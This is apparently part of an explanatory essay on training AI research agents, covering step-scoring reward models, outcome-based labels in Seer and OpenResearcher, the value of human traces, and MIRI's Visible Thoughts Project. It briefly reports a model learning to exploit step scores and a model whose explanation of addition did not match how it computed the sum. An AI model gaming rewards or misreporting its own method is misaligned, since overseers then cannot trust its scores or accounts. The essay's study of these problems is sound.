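DeepSeek tried using a model that scores individual reasoning steps during training, then abandoned it. According to its preprint, steps in general reasoning were hard to define and hard to check for correctness, and the model being trained learned to exploit the scores. DeepSeek still considered such scoring good for ranking finished attempts, which is how OpenAI had used it in 2023.

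Rating actions also takes a lot of time, especially in web research, where a rater has to read the page before judging what someone did with it. The traces in *OpenResearcher* contain about 5.1 million actions, which would take 85,000 hours to rate at one minute each.

Newer systems therefore estimate the value of a step from how the search ended. *Seer* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained one model to predict what a search or page visit would return and another to score the resulting situation. Before each step, a research agent proposes several actions, compares their predicted results and carries out only the best one. This raised a small model's accuracy from 13.6% to 41.7% on GAIA, a test that requires looking things up and using tools.

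The labels came from the outcome of each search, without anyone rating the steps. If a search ended in a correct answer, each point in it received a label of γ raised to the number of steps remaining, where γ is slightly below 1. If it ended in a wrong answer, every point received 0, including those after sensible steps.

These labels favour quick finishes. Suppose γ is 0.95 (an invented value) and the agent has an 80% chance of being right if it answers now. Checking another source takes one more step, so it raises the agent's score only if it lifts that chance above 0.80 / 0.95, or about 84%. A careful researcher might check for a smaller gain, particularly on a medical question. The developer could have experts rate a few hundred steps to find out whether the scores penalise checks they consider necessary.

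### What human traces can add

Human work is most useful for training when the results can't be scored automatically. Guo and colleagues accept that training on examples is crucial for open-ended questions and creative writing. But these examples could be finished answers rather than traces. People can also compare pairs of answers, which improved WebGPT more than further demonstrations would have. A trace is worth the extra expense when the finished answer doesn't show what made it good, such as the sources someone read and rejected.

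Developers who record people still face the difficulty of scoring, because they have to decide whose work to copy. One solution is to test demonstrators on questions with known answers, as in the study of fact-checkers and historians, and then record the best of them on questions without known answers.

Human traces can also show when to stop or admit doubt. *OpenResearcher* told its teacher model to finish only when it was confident, and discarded searches that reached no conclusive answer. Many of the remaining training traces end in a wrong answer, but hardly any end with the conclusion that the evidence isn't there. An expert might reach that conclusion after ten minutes and explain what is missing. Collectors can record such moments if they keep unfinished sessions and don't pay only for answers.

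Another argument for human traces is that learning from them may keep a model's methods readable. R1-Zero's mixing of languages shows what can happen when training rewards only the answer. DeepSeek later added a reward for sticking to one language, which made the text easier to read but slightly lowered the model's performance. However, *DeepSeek-R1* warns that the conversational first person, a style that comes from the developers' choices, may lead users to trust the model more than they should. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* quotes a peer reviewer of the Nature paper who thinks it is too early to draw conclusions about what is happening inside the model. Separate tests, such as those described in the previous section, are needed to check whether readable reasoning is also faithful.

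In November 2021, before reasoning models existed, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, offered $200,000 in prizes for the first parts of a data set of readable reasoning, and a further $1 million for anyone who could produce it on a large scale. Contributors would write text adventure games and add the thoughts of the author running each game, such as what the player was probably paying attention to. MIRI hypothesized that training models to produce "visible thoughts" would make them easier to understand, and it was not trying to make them more capable.

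MIRI's *Visible Thoughts Project and Bounty Announcement* specifies that the thoughts should help produce the story, and excludes explanations of what had already happened. This is close to the distinction between thinking aloud and explaining. But the contributors were writing for readers and for money, so their thoughts would probably have been tidier than recorded speech.

By March 2023 MIRI had replaced the early prizes with a flat payment of $10 per step, and in May 2024 it closed the project. Harlan (2024) recalls in *MIRI's May 2024 Newsletter* that MIRI had thought the idea promising but a long shot, and had hoped the money would attract someone who could build an organisation around it. Testing the hypothesis would have required training a model on the data, so the closure doesn't show that the hypothesis was wrong. Four months later OpenAI announced o1, which wrote out its reasoning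 before answering and had learned to do so largely through rewards.

### A capable assistant or a human-like one

A model can perform about as well as people while working differently. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 on a task in which players discover new elements by combining the ones they have. The model came close to human performance, but spent more of its attempts than people did on new combinations that failed. A user who only wants the results may not care about the difference.

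Human traces matter a great deal when a model is meant to predict how people will search, for example to test a library's website before it launches. The model should miss the second page of results and trust an official-looking logo about as often as people do. Rewards for correct answers would train those mistakes away. The objection that human examples limit a model's performance doesn't apply here, because the goal is to match human performance.

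For a capable assistant, resembling people is useful only if it improves the answers or helps users check them. A model could clearly describe a method that no person would use. It could also give a human-sounding explanation that doesn't match its method, like the model that described carrying the 1 when adding but had computed the sum another way.

A developer can combine several kinds of data, for example a few hundred expert sessions first, then rewards on questions with checkable answers. The table lists a suggested starting point for each purpose.

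| Purpose | Main data or training signal | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Answering factual questions | Rewards for correct answers, after some demonstrations | Include questions with no findable answer, and give credit for admitting it |
| Giving a small model a larger one's search skills | Traces from the larger model | Make sure the evidence was available to it, and read a sample of its "correct" traces |
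| Choosing the next step during a search | Scores learned from how past searches ended | Have people rate a sample, especially of extra checks |
| Writing reports on open questions | Expert demonstrations and people's comparisons of finished reports | Test the experts on questions with known answers |
| Knowing when to stop or express doubt | Expert traces, including unfinished sessions | Don't pay only for answers |
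| Making the assistant's work easy to check | Clear reasoning text that people have written or edited | Test whether the text affects what the model does |
| Predicting how people search | Logs of people's own tasks, with their mistakes left in | Don't reward correct answers |
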